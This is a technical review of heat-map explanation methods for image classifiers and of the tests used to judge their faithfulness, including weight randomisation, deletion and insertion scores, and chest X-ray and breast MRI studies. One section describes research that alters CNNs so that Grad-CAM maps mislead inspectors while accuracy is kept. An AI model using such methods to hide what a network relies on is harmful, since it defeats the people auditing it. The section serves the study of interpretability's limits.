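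This extends the masked-network result to a second type of network. ResNet152 normally ends in global average pooling, which would make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM identical. But in DiFull, each classifier pools only its own quarter of the grid, so the gradients are zero elsewhere and Grad-CAM's gradient averaging again causes an error.

Rao and colleagues call DiFull a necessary but not sufficient test, since it cannot check the heat within the correct photograph. For example, Layer-CAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, so a disconnected cell stays blank. But if two features contribute −4 and 3 at the same cell, Layer-CAM shows 3, although the cell lowers the score by 1 overall.

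### Networks altered to mislead Grad-CAM

Other researchers have deliberately changed networks so that the heat map misleads while the predictions stay the same. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this to VGG-16 by adding one feature map to its last convolutional layer.

The two-cell example shows how their simplest method works. Add a second feature map that is 100 in both cells for every image, give both cells a weight of 100, and subtract 20,000 from the score. The additions cancel out, so the score is still 6 and would be unchanged for any other image. But the new feature map adds 10,000 to each cell of the heat map:

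| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM before | 8 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM after | 10,008 | 10,004 |
| HiResCAM before | −4 | 10 |
| HiResCAM after | 9,996 | 10,010 |

Both maps are almost completely flat once scaled for display. HiResCAM's proof still holds, because each cell adds about 10,000 to the score before the constant cancels it. An exact division of the score can therefore be useless as an explanation if most of what it divides is unrelated to the image.

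Viering and colleagues made four altered networks:

1. The first gave a flat heat map for every image.
2. The second always gave a picture of a smiley face.
3. The third gave a meaningless pattern that varied with the image, so it was less obviously wrong.
4. The fourth gave the normal map unless the image contained a smiley sticker, in which case the map marked the sticker.

All four had an accuracy of 71.6% on the original validation images, the same as the unaltered network.

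They admit that someone who inspects the network's structure may notice the additions. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, avoided this by changing only the weights. They trained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 further, with a penalty for heat maps that differed from the ones they wanted. For some of the resulting networks, the heat maps marked the border of every image. For others, the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" were swapped on images containing both. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 1. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) later showed theoretically that one can alter a network to produce any chosen explanation without changing any of its class probabilities on the data.

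The ResNet50 result is also a problem for HiResCAM. At the last block of that network, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, which divides the class score correctly among the cells. The extra training must therefore have changed what the cells contribute. The border cells may have started to carry information about the object in the middle, which their large receptive fields would allow. Or they may have added similar amounts to every class score, which would cancel out in the softmax. In either case, a correct map of the cells would not show which pixels mattered.

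### What deliberate alteration shows about ordinary networks

Networks are not ordinarily trained to mislead anyone, however. Viering and colleagues largely accept this, and write that Grad-CAM is not "broken" for normally trained models. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), which concerns language models, likewise distinguishes such worst cases from the natural failures of explanation methods. As with altered feature visualisations, the attacks matter mainly to people judging a network they did not train, and they are little evidence of how often an ordinary network's heat maps are wrong.

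Viering and colleagues answer that Grad-CAM depends on unknown assumptions about the weights and architecture, which ordinary training might violate by accident. This is possible, but they give no example. They also appeal to implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that give the same output for every input must have the same explanation. That seems too strict for a method that explains an inner layer, since two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways. The principle is more convincing here, because the added feature map does not help the network classify images.

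The reply is less convincing for the masked network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained it in the usual way, without targeting Grad-CAM or any other explanation method. Grad-CAM failed because only some positions mattered. An ordinary VGG-16 has no mask, but its first fully connected layer also has separate weights for each position, and Grad-CAM averages over those differences too.

The mask is still an extreme case. It shows that the error can occur without any intention to mislead, but not how large the error is in an unmasked network. The best evidence of its size is Draelos and Carin's distances, but these are hard to interpret, and their networks also had a modified final part.

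### Defences and repairs since 2025

Cai partly defends the averaging of gradients in Grad-CAM. The argument starts from Shapley values, which give each cell its average effect on the score when added to every possible combination of the other cells. If the score is roughly linear near the image, adding a cell has the same effect in every combination. That effect is the cell's activations multiplied by their gradients, which is its HiResCAM entry. Grad-CAM loses this match with Shapley values, but Cai argues that averaging may still help because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while feature maps preserve the layout of the image more reliably.

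Cai compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With VGG-16, keeping only the regions the map marked lowered the network's confidence by an average of 22.67% for Grad-CAM and 25.07% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's smaller drop seems to favour averaging, though its maps also had slightly more total heat and so kept more of each photograph. A combined score that penalises extra heat put HiResCAM marginally ahead, 78.39 to 78.14. Cai also warns that a fake map marking all but one pixel can score almost perfectly on some of these measures.

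*Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a comparison on images of prostate tissue, also had mixed results. HiResCAM's maps agreed well with occlusion maps and, like them, showed regions that counted against cancer. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the image in the order given by each map, CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better.

The most recent repair is *SVD-Fusion CAM*, from November 2026. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then splits the table into patterns, from the strongest to the weakest. Each pattern is one arrangement of values over the cells, scaled separately for each feature map. Grad-CAM also uses one shared arrangement, but it is always flat. The paper proves that this flat arrangement fits the gradients worse than the strongest pattern does, unless that pattern is also flat,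 in which case the two fit equally well. In the two-cell example, the strongest pattern reproduces the gradients of −1 and 5 exactly, while Grad-CAM replaces them with 2 and 2.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* keeps only the few strongest patterns, while HiResCAM in effect keeps them all. A cell whose gradients are all zero stays at zero in every pattern, so the paper's method should also leave the cells behind a mask blank. The researchers compared the three approaches at one layer by dividing the share of heat inside the target by the target's share of the image. A uniform map would score 1.

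| | Brain scans | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 |
| *SVD-Fusion CAM*, one layer | 2.19 | 1.72 |

HiResCAM did better than Grad-CAM on both, unlike in Draelos and Carin's outline test, which used a different measure and different networks. The new method did better still by discarding the weaker patterns in the gradients, which concentrated the heat on the target but made the map a less exact account of how the score responds to the activations. The strongest pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the gradients' total squared size, and the first five for 63–69%.

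## Randomising a network's weights to test both kinds of picture

To detect when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to modify a network and train it specially. An easier test, which works on any network, is to replace the learned weights with random numbers, make the explanation again for the same photograph, and compare the two pictures.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs. If its picture for "dog" matches the trained network's, that picture cannot explain what the trained network learned. But a picture that changes with the weights may still be wrong. Grad-CAM's maps for the masked network depended on the weights and still marked an area that the network could not use. A program that used the weights only to seed random noise would also give a different picture for every network, without explaining any of them. The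 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats passing the test as a necessary condition, which even the most naive method should satisfy.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a standard test. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, making new maps at each stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

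Their ImageNet network was Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation between the pixel values.
- The same correlation after removing the minus signs, so that evidence for and against a class counts alike.
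- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern within small windows and is 1 for identical maps.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

They used the last two only for ImageNet. As a check, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures were close to zero.

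| Method | When the weights became random | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | The map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, but SSIM stayed high | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | The signs changed, but the outline stayed | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | The signs changed, but the outline stayed | Mixed |

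Integrated gradients averages the gradients over copies of the image that range from black to full brightness, then multiplies the average by the image.

Guided backpropagation also failed outside ImageNet. For an X-ray of a hand, it produced practically indistinguishable pictures from a network trained to estimate bone age and from the same network with random weights.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as it did for the two methods that failed. The Guided Grad-CAM result also suggests that the heat maps changed only moderately. Guided Grad-CAM pictures are blank wherever the heat map is zero, so if they barely changed, the heat map presumably stayed above zero over most of the object.

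### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could do this only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

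The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation pictures also changed visibly, but the one for a handwritten 0 still gave positive values to most of the digit. Someone who saw only that picture could easily accept it as an explanation, although the network had learned nothing that would help it recognise a new 0.

The two methods that multiply by the image had a similar problem. The background of an MNIST image is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore always shows. Whether these methods appear sensitive to the weights depends on how the pictures are compared. On Inception v3, the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, while the ordinary correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

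### Why a random network still draws outlines

Adebayo and colleagues found that the pictures that failed the test resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical, untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness. They traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions.

In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. Where the image is uniform, they are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs differs. The table shows an example with a row of seven pixels (1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1) and two unrelated kernels. It omits the two end pixels, which fewer kernel positions cover.

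| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with kernel (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient with kernel (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Both gradients are constant except at the fourth and fifth pixels, where the brightness drops from 3 to 1. An untrained network can therefore produce an outline in the picture. This effect is simpler than the image recovery that Nie and colleagues proved for guided backpropagation, and it also occurs with the plain gradient. In deeper networks, much noisier gradients hide the outline.

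Adebayo and colleagues accept that a picture may reveal something about a network's architecture even if it doesn't depend on the weights. Information about the architecture would rarely help someone who wants to know why a photograph got its label.

Indirect explanations need a modified test. A deconvnet picture that starts from a kernel in layer 3, or an image rebuilt from that layer's activations, does not use the layers above layer 3, so randomising them cannot change it. A fair test would randomise layer 3 and the layers below it.

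### When the correct map looks like the untrained one

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network's map may mark the digit because it is the only thing there, and a trained network's map should mark it because the digit determines the label. The two maps then match even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs usually have one object near the middle, so they may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

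They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map:

1. They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, the guided backpropagation pictures from this network clearly differed from those of a random one.
2. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the guided pictures marked the addition for the first network and the digit for the second.
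3. They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. The guided picture marked only the espresso, while the pictures from a random network and from an ordinary pretrained one marked both.

The plain gradient did as well as guided backpropagation on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld don't see the randomisation test as a reason to prefer the gradient. They judged the pictures by eye, from a few examples.

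These results refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They fit the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the picture is a copy of the image after trained convolutional layers have filtered it. A network can learn to filter out the baboon if the baboon is irrelevant to its task. But the experiments vary the network and not the class to be explained, so they do not show that the picture for "banana" would differ from the picture for "espresso".

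The objection also does little to help someone explain how a network classified an ordinary photograph. If a trained and a random network give the same picture for a photograph of a dog, the picture may be correct, but it is no evidence that the trained network used the dog, because the viewer would have seen the same picture even if it hadn't.

### What random upper layers leave unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation does badly in the weight randomisation test, but it beat the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image and integrated gradients in an occlusion test. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 patches that each map ranked highest, one after another. The network's confidence fell faster with the patches chosen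 by guided backpropagation.

This is weaker support for guided backpropagation than it seems. Blurring the main object will lower the confidence of almost any good classifier, so a method that only outlines the main object should do well. A useful control would be to produce guided backpropagation pictures from a network with random weights and test them on the trained network in the same way.

Their criticism of the randomisation test is stronger. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained, so a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make the lake affect the output. In a class activation map, a cell where every feature map is zero also stays blank, whatever weights are used to combine the maps.

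Strong activations also tend to stay important after randomisation. Suppose a unit receives two activations, 5 and 1, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero. If the 5 contributes positively, there is only about a 6% chance that the 1 contributes more, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. The brightest parts of a feature map will therefore usually dominate the new explanation too.

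Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in the last block of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar. This matters mainly when one randomises a single layer, because the version of the test that starts from the top randomises the output layer first, which makes the class scores meaningless at once.

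The result can depend heavily on how the layers are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method for explaining how far apart a network places two images, using images of a bee and a fly. The correlation with the original map stayed between −0.24 and 0.28 when the randomisation moved down from the top layer, and between −0.18 and 0.30 when it moved up from the bottom. When only one layer was randomised at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.92.

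### A similarity measure that rewards noise

Binder and colleagues also found a fault in SSIM. It multiplies two factors, one for brightness and one for pattern. The second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. Since a low SSIM counts as a good result, pure noise gets a nearly perfect score.

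Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps do well on the randomisation test. The test cannot separate the effect of the new weights from noise that was already in the maps.

The formula may also explain Grad-CAM's high SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat within such a window. Both variances are then close to zero, so $C$ dominates and the factor is close to 1. Two heat maps could mark quite different places and still match in most windows. Using SSIM can therefore make the randomisation test too easy to pass for methods with noisy maps and too hard for those with smooth maps.

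Binder and colleagues do not reject the basic idea that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. It averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph, for both the trained and the randomised network. It also randomises from the bottom up, which destroys the strong activations that Binder and colleagues were concerned about.

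As expected, the gradient methods did worse once the noise was lower, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap between methods. The results had nearly stopped changing by 50 copies, so more averaging would probably not close the gap.

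The second repair, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of the map's values that fall into bin $b$ of a histogram. If 90% of the original map's values fall into one bin and 10% into another, its complexity is 0.33. If the random network's values are spread evenly over four bins, the complexity is 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3. A positive $q$ supports the method, because a network with random weights should give a less orderly explanation.

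This avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but a histogram does not record where the values are. If the heat moved from the dog to the sofa without changing its strength, $q$ would be zero. The measure is therefore useful alongside a pixel-by-pixel comparison but cannot replace one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, pairs it with a test that compares the maps for two classes.

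The failure of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs is the 2018 result that holds up best. Reducing noise barely changed guided backpropagation's result, and other researchers had reached the same conclusion without SSIM. The gradient passed the test, which shows that it responds to the weights but not that its maps are good. Grad-CAM also passed, but that result needs support from a measure that suits smooth maps, such as rank correlation.

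### CAM variants under randomisation in 2026

*SVD-Fusion CAM* reports such a comparison for ten kinds of heat map. The researchers used an EfficientNet-B1 that classified brain scans with 97.9% accuracy. They randomised the final classifier, then further layers, and measured the absolute rank correlation between the new and original maps on 60 scans. They repeated this with five sets of random weights. The last column gives pointing-game scores, the share of 859 tumour scans on which the map peaked inside the tumour.

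| Method | Correlation, classifier random | Correlation, random down to a middle block | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 0.54 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 0.55 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 0.36 | 23.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.28 | 7.2% |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.26 | 20.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.28 | 19.9% |
| *SVD-Fusion CAM*, one layer | 0.31 | 0.35 | 25.8% |
| *SVD-Fusion CAM*, two layers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 43.3% |
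| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 0.28 | 25.4% |
| PCG-CAM | 0.24 | 0.32 | 24.6% |

LayerCAM beat every other existing method in the pointing game, but its maps barely changed when the classifier's weights were randomised. It can evidently find a tumour without using the weights that turn features into a diagnosis, so its good localisation is weak evidence that it explains the diagnosis.

The intact feature maps alone cannot explain a correlation of 0.92, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM used the same feature maps and their correlations fell to about 0.3. This holds even if, following Binder and colleagues, one expects a faithful map to keep much of its structure when the feature maps are intact.

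A more likely cause is that LayerCAM keeps only positive gradients. If most feature maps are active in the same part of a scan, any positive mixture of them will be brightest there, whatever the weights. Negative weights would let some feature maps cancel others. Grad-CAM++ also drops negative gradients, and it has the next highest correlation, leaving aside Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM's correlation had to be 1.00 because it never uses the classifier.

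The LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM maps depend on learned features, but hardly at all on how the classifier uses them. Randomising the classifier leaves the trained convolutional layers in place, and both correlations fell to about 0.55 when the randomisation reached a middle block. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that the maps depend largely on image structure and not on what the network learned.

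The researchers were proposing a rival method, and they ran LayerCAM only on the deepest layer, although its designers meant it to use shallower layers too. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to compare all methods at the same layer. The randomisation result does not especially favour their own method, since HiResCAM and PCG-CAM had lower correlations at the first stage. LayerCAM's lead over the other existing methods was also specific to the brain scans. On the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, it scored 84.8% in the pointing game, behind Grad-CAM's 89.0% and HiResCAM's 91.4%.

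The smaller differences in the table mean little, because once the middle block was random, the results for most methods varied more between sets of random weights than between methods. Even unrelated maps would have an average correlation above zero, because the researchers ignored the sign of the correlation and the deepest layer has only 64 cells. For 64 independent values, chance gives an average of about 0.1, and smooth maps would give more because their neighbouring cells resemble each other. Grad-CAM's 0.33 therefore shows a large change, but not how much of the original explanation remained.

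## Heat maps on medical scans

A network that reads chest X-rays might report a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a probability of 90%. A heat map could help the radiologist decide whether to trust that result. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* explains that the map could show whether the network focuses on the same areas as the physician or on irrelevant parts of the image.

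A heat map that misses the disease may be an inaccurate picture of a network that did use the diseased area, or an accurate picture of a network that used something else. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, give the example of a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Much of the tube lies outside the area that a radiologist would outline, so an accurate map of such a network would look wrong.

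A hospital should change the explanation method if the map is inaccurate, but should not use the network if the network itself is unsound. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, point out that poor localisation alone cannot show whether the map or the network is at fault. Their "nightmare scenario" is rejecting a sound network because of a bad map. The opposite mistake seems at least as dangerous, because if a bad map happens to mark the lung while the network relies on a tube in the image, nobody will think to investigate.

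### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Saporta and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on networks that detected ten findings in chest X-rays, including lung lesions, enlarged hearts and medical devices. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others outlined them independently to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured overlap (shared area divided by total area) and hit rate (the pointing game).

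Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best but was still well below the radiologists. On average, its hit rate was 29.4% lower and its overlap 24.0% lower (26.6% in an earlier version of the paper). The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape.

Overlap is a strict measure, because radiologists also disagree about where a finding ends. Their highest average overlap was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. One heat map for fluid around the lung counted as a hit even though its overlap was only 0.078.

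The result for medical devices suggests a fault in the maps. The network detected devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 means that every image with a device scores higher than every image without one. Yet Grad-CAM's strongest point fell on the device only about 36% of the time. The network could have relied on other signs that a patient had a device, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a simpler explanation. Its 14 by 14 cells covered X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 140 pixels across, much wider than a thin tube.

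Arun and colleagues had compared eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. Their localisation score, the area under a precision-recall curve, is high when a map marks most of the diseased pixels and few others.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, worst to best | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| Average of the outlines for other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

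The second row uses the same map for every patient. Only XRAI, which ranks whole regions of the image, did significantly better than this map. Arun and colleagues recommend training a separate network to locate the disease if the user wants its location. This is sensible, but the second network's outline does not explain the first network's diagnosis.

They also tested repeatability by training the same kind of network twice and comparing the heat maps with SSIM, the image similarity measure used in the weight randomisation test. For pneumothorax, XRAI was the most repeatable heat map method, scoring 0.643, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. With two different architectures, XRAI's score fell to 0.487. Heat maps that change when the network is retrained are inconvenient in a hospital, but they may be faithful, because two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis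 from different evidence. The outlining networks, by contrast, are trained towards the same answer.

In the weight randomisation test, which checks whether a method's maps depend on the network's weights, Grad-CAM passed on both collections and XRAI failed on both, despite its good localisation. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed when Adebayo and colleagues tested it. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps for the trained and random networks were less alike than its maps for two different X-rays.

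### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion scores in *RISE* to test heat maps without human annotations. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as one removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same area as one restores pixels in that order, so higher is better.

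Suppose that a scan has four patches: a lesion, healthy lung, background, and a text label that one hospital adds to its scans. The network has learned to rely mostly on the label. It gives "disease" a probability of 0.9 for the full scan, 0.8 without the lesion, 0.3 without the label and 0.1 without either. The other two patches have no effect. Here are the results for two maps:

| | Map A | Map B |
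|---|---|---|
| Order of patches | Label, lesion, lung, background | Lesion, lung, background, label |
| Probability during deletion | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.725 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.350 |

For map A, each step covers a quarter of the image, so the deletion score is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.250. Map A scores better on both measures because it correctly shows that the network depends on the label, although a radiologist would prefer map B, which puts the lesion first.

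The deletion and insertion scores can disagree because deletion favours maps that highlight regions necessary for the network's prediction, while insertion favours maps that highlight sufficient ones. If a scan shows two lesions and either is enough for the prediction, restoring one raises the probability at once, but removing one barely lowers it.

### How the replacement and the patch size affect the ranking

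Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the missing pixels with a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They noted that restoring an oval region on a plain background could lead a classifier to classify the image as a balloon, while a blurred background avoids sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

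The colour used to cover parts of a scan can reverse the ranking of two heat maps. Suppose that a network recognises a lesion as a bright spot surrounded by dark tissue. Covering the lesion in black removes the spot, and the predicted probability of a lesion falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Covering it in white leaves a bright spot, so the probability stays at 0.9. Covering the surrounding tissue in black changes little, but covering it in white hides the contrast and lowers the probability. A map that ranks the lesion first therefore scores better with black, and one that ranks the surrounding tissue first scores better with white.

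Patch size can have the same effect. Suppose an image is a row of four squares and the network uses only the first. The probability is 0.9 with that square and 0.1 without it.

| | Map C | Map D |
|---|---|---|
| Values for the four squares | 9, 0, 5, 5 | 5, 6, 4, 4 |
| Deletion score, one square at a time | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average values for the two pairs | 4.5, 5 | 5.5, 4 |
| Deletion score, one pair at a time | 0.70 | 0.30 |

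Map C correctly ranks the first square highest, so it wins when the test removes single squares. When the test removes pairs, the zero in the second square lowers the first pair's average, and map C loses.

The map's resolution also matters, but studies disagree about how. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, however, recommends the coarser of its two versions for deletion, after tests on brain scans and everyday photographs. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) found that Grad-CAM's broad maps of signing hands did better than the sharper maps of Grad-CAM++ on both scores.

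As a control, Ahmed and Syfullah also removed pixels in random order. The deletion score was 0.211 for the random order and 0.081 for Grad-CAM, so the map clearly contained information about what the network used. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested chest X-rays with a score that measures the prediction as more of the image becomes visible. Surprisingly, Grad-CAM got 0.594 and a random mask got 0.683. The researchers advised caution about the score, partly because Grad-CAM's maps looked better to them. A better reason for caution is that a random mask keeps pieces of the whole X-ray, which the network may recognise more easily than one isolated region.

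### The 2026 breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined these choices on breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from the ODELIA challenge, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split the scans into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, keeping each patient's scans in the same group.

The classifier was a Medical Slice Transformer, which treats a three-dimensional scan as a series of flat slices. A pretrained vision transformer converts each slice into numerical features, and a second transformer combines them. It was only moderately accurate, classifying 57% of the test scans correctly. It found 53% of the malignant cases, and 77% of its "malignant" labels were right.

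The study compared seven explanation methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout show the transformer's attention and do not depend on the class. Gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine attention with the gradients for a class. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

For deletion, Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways to remove a patch:

- Black replaced it with a value ten standard deviations below the average.
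- White replaced it with a value ten standard deviations above the average.
- Minimum intensity replaced it with the darkest value in that scan.
- Attention masking made the transformer ignore the patch, so no replacement was necessary.

These are the deletion scores for the methods that depend on the class, averaged over the three classes:

| | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
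|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The paper gives two figures for GMAR with attention masking. With the higher one, HiResCAM moves from last place to fourth.

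Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods in every column of Poolpol and colleagues' results, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The order of the methods below them also changed only slightly. These results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that the ranking depends strongly on how one removes the patches.

The choice of replacement had a much larger effect on whether the maps seemed to contain any information. With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order, probably because such extreme values overwhelmed the network whichever patches they covered. If a network gives the same output for every scan, its probabilities for the three classes average exactly one third, and all the scores in the black column are close to that. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score was far below the random one.

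Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, since a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them wrongly. A scan with missing patches may also be unfamiliar to the network, even without strange pixel values.

On insertion, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, gradient attention rollout 0.621 and a random order 0.505. Over the first 30% of the deletion steps, gradient attention rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 versus 0.117), again within the margin of error. The researchers list patch size among the choices that can affect the results but did not vary it.

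The third comparison concerned class. It seems unfair to compare a map made for "malignant" with an attention map that is the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made general versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over all three classes. These are the deletion scores with attention masking:

| | Map for one class | Map for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
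| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage over the random score of 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that part of its success came from using class information, not from a better way of explaining. This may be right, but the general versions also used absolute gradients instead of a ReLU, which could itself have made the maps worse. And a person who asks why a scan was labelled "malignant" wants a map that uses class information.

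HiResCAM's poor result does not contradict its proof, which does not cover this transformer.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend testing maps quantitatively before interpreting them clinically, rather than judging them by whether they look medically plausible. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific maps marked the lesion, yet their scores differed considerably. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had similar scores but visibly different maps, so a good score does not identify one correct map. They also recommend attention masking for transformers and separate comparisons for class-specific and class-independent methods.

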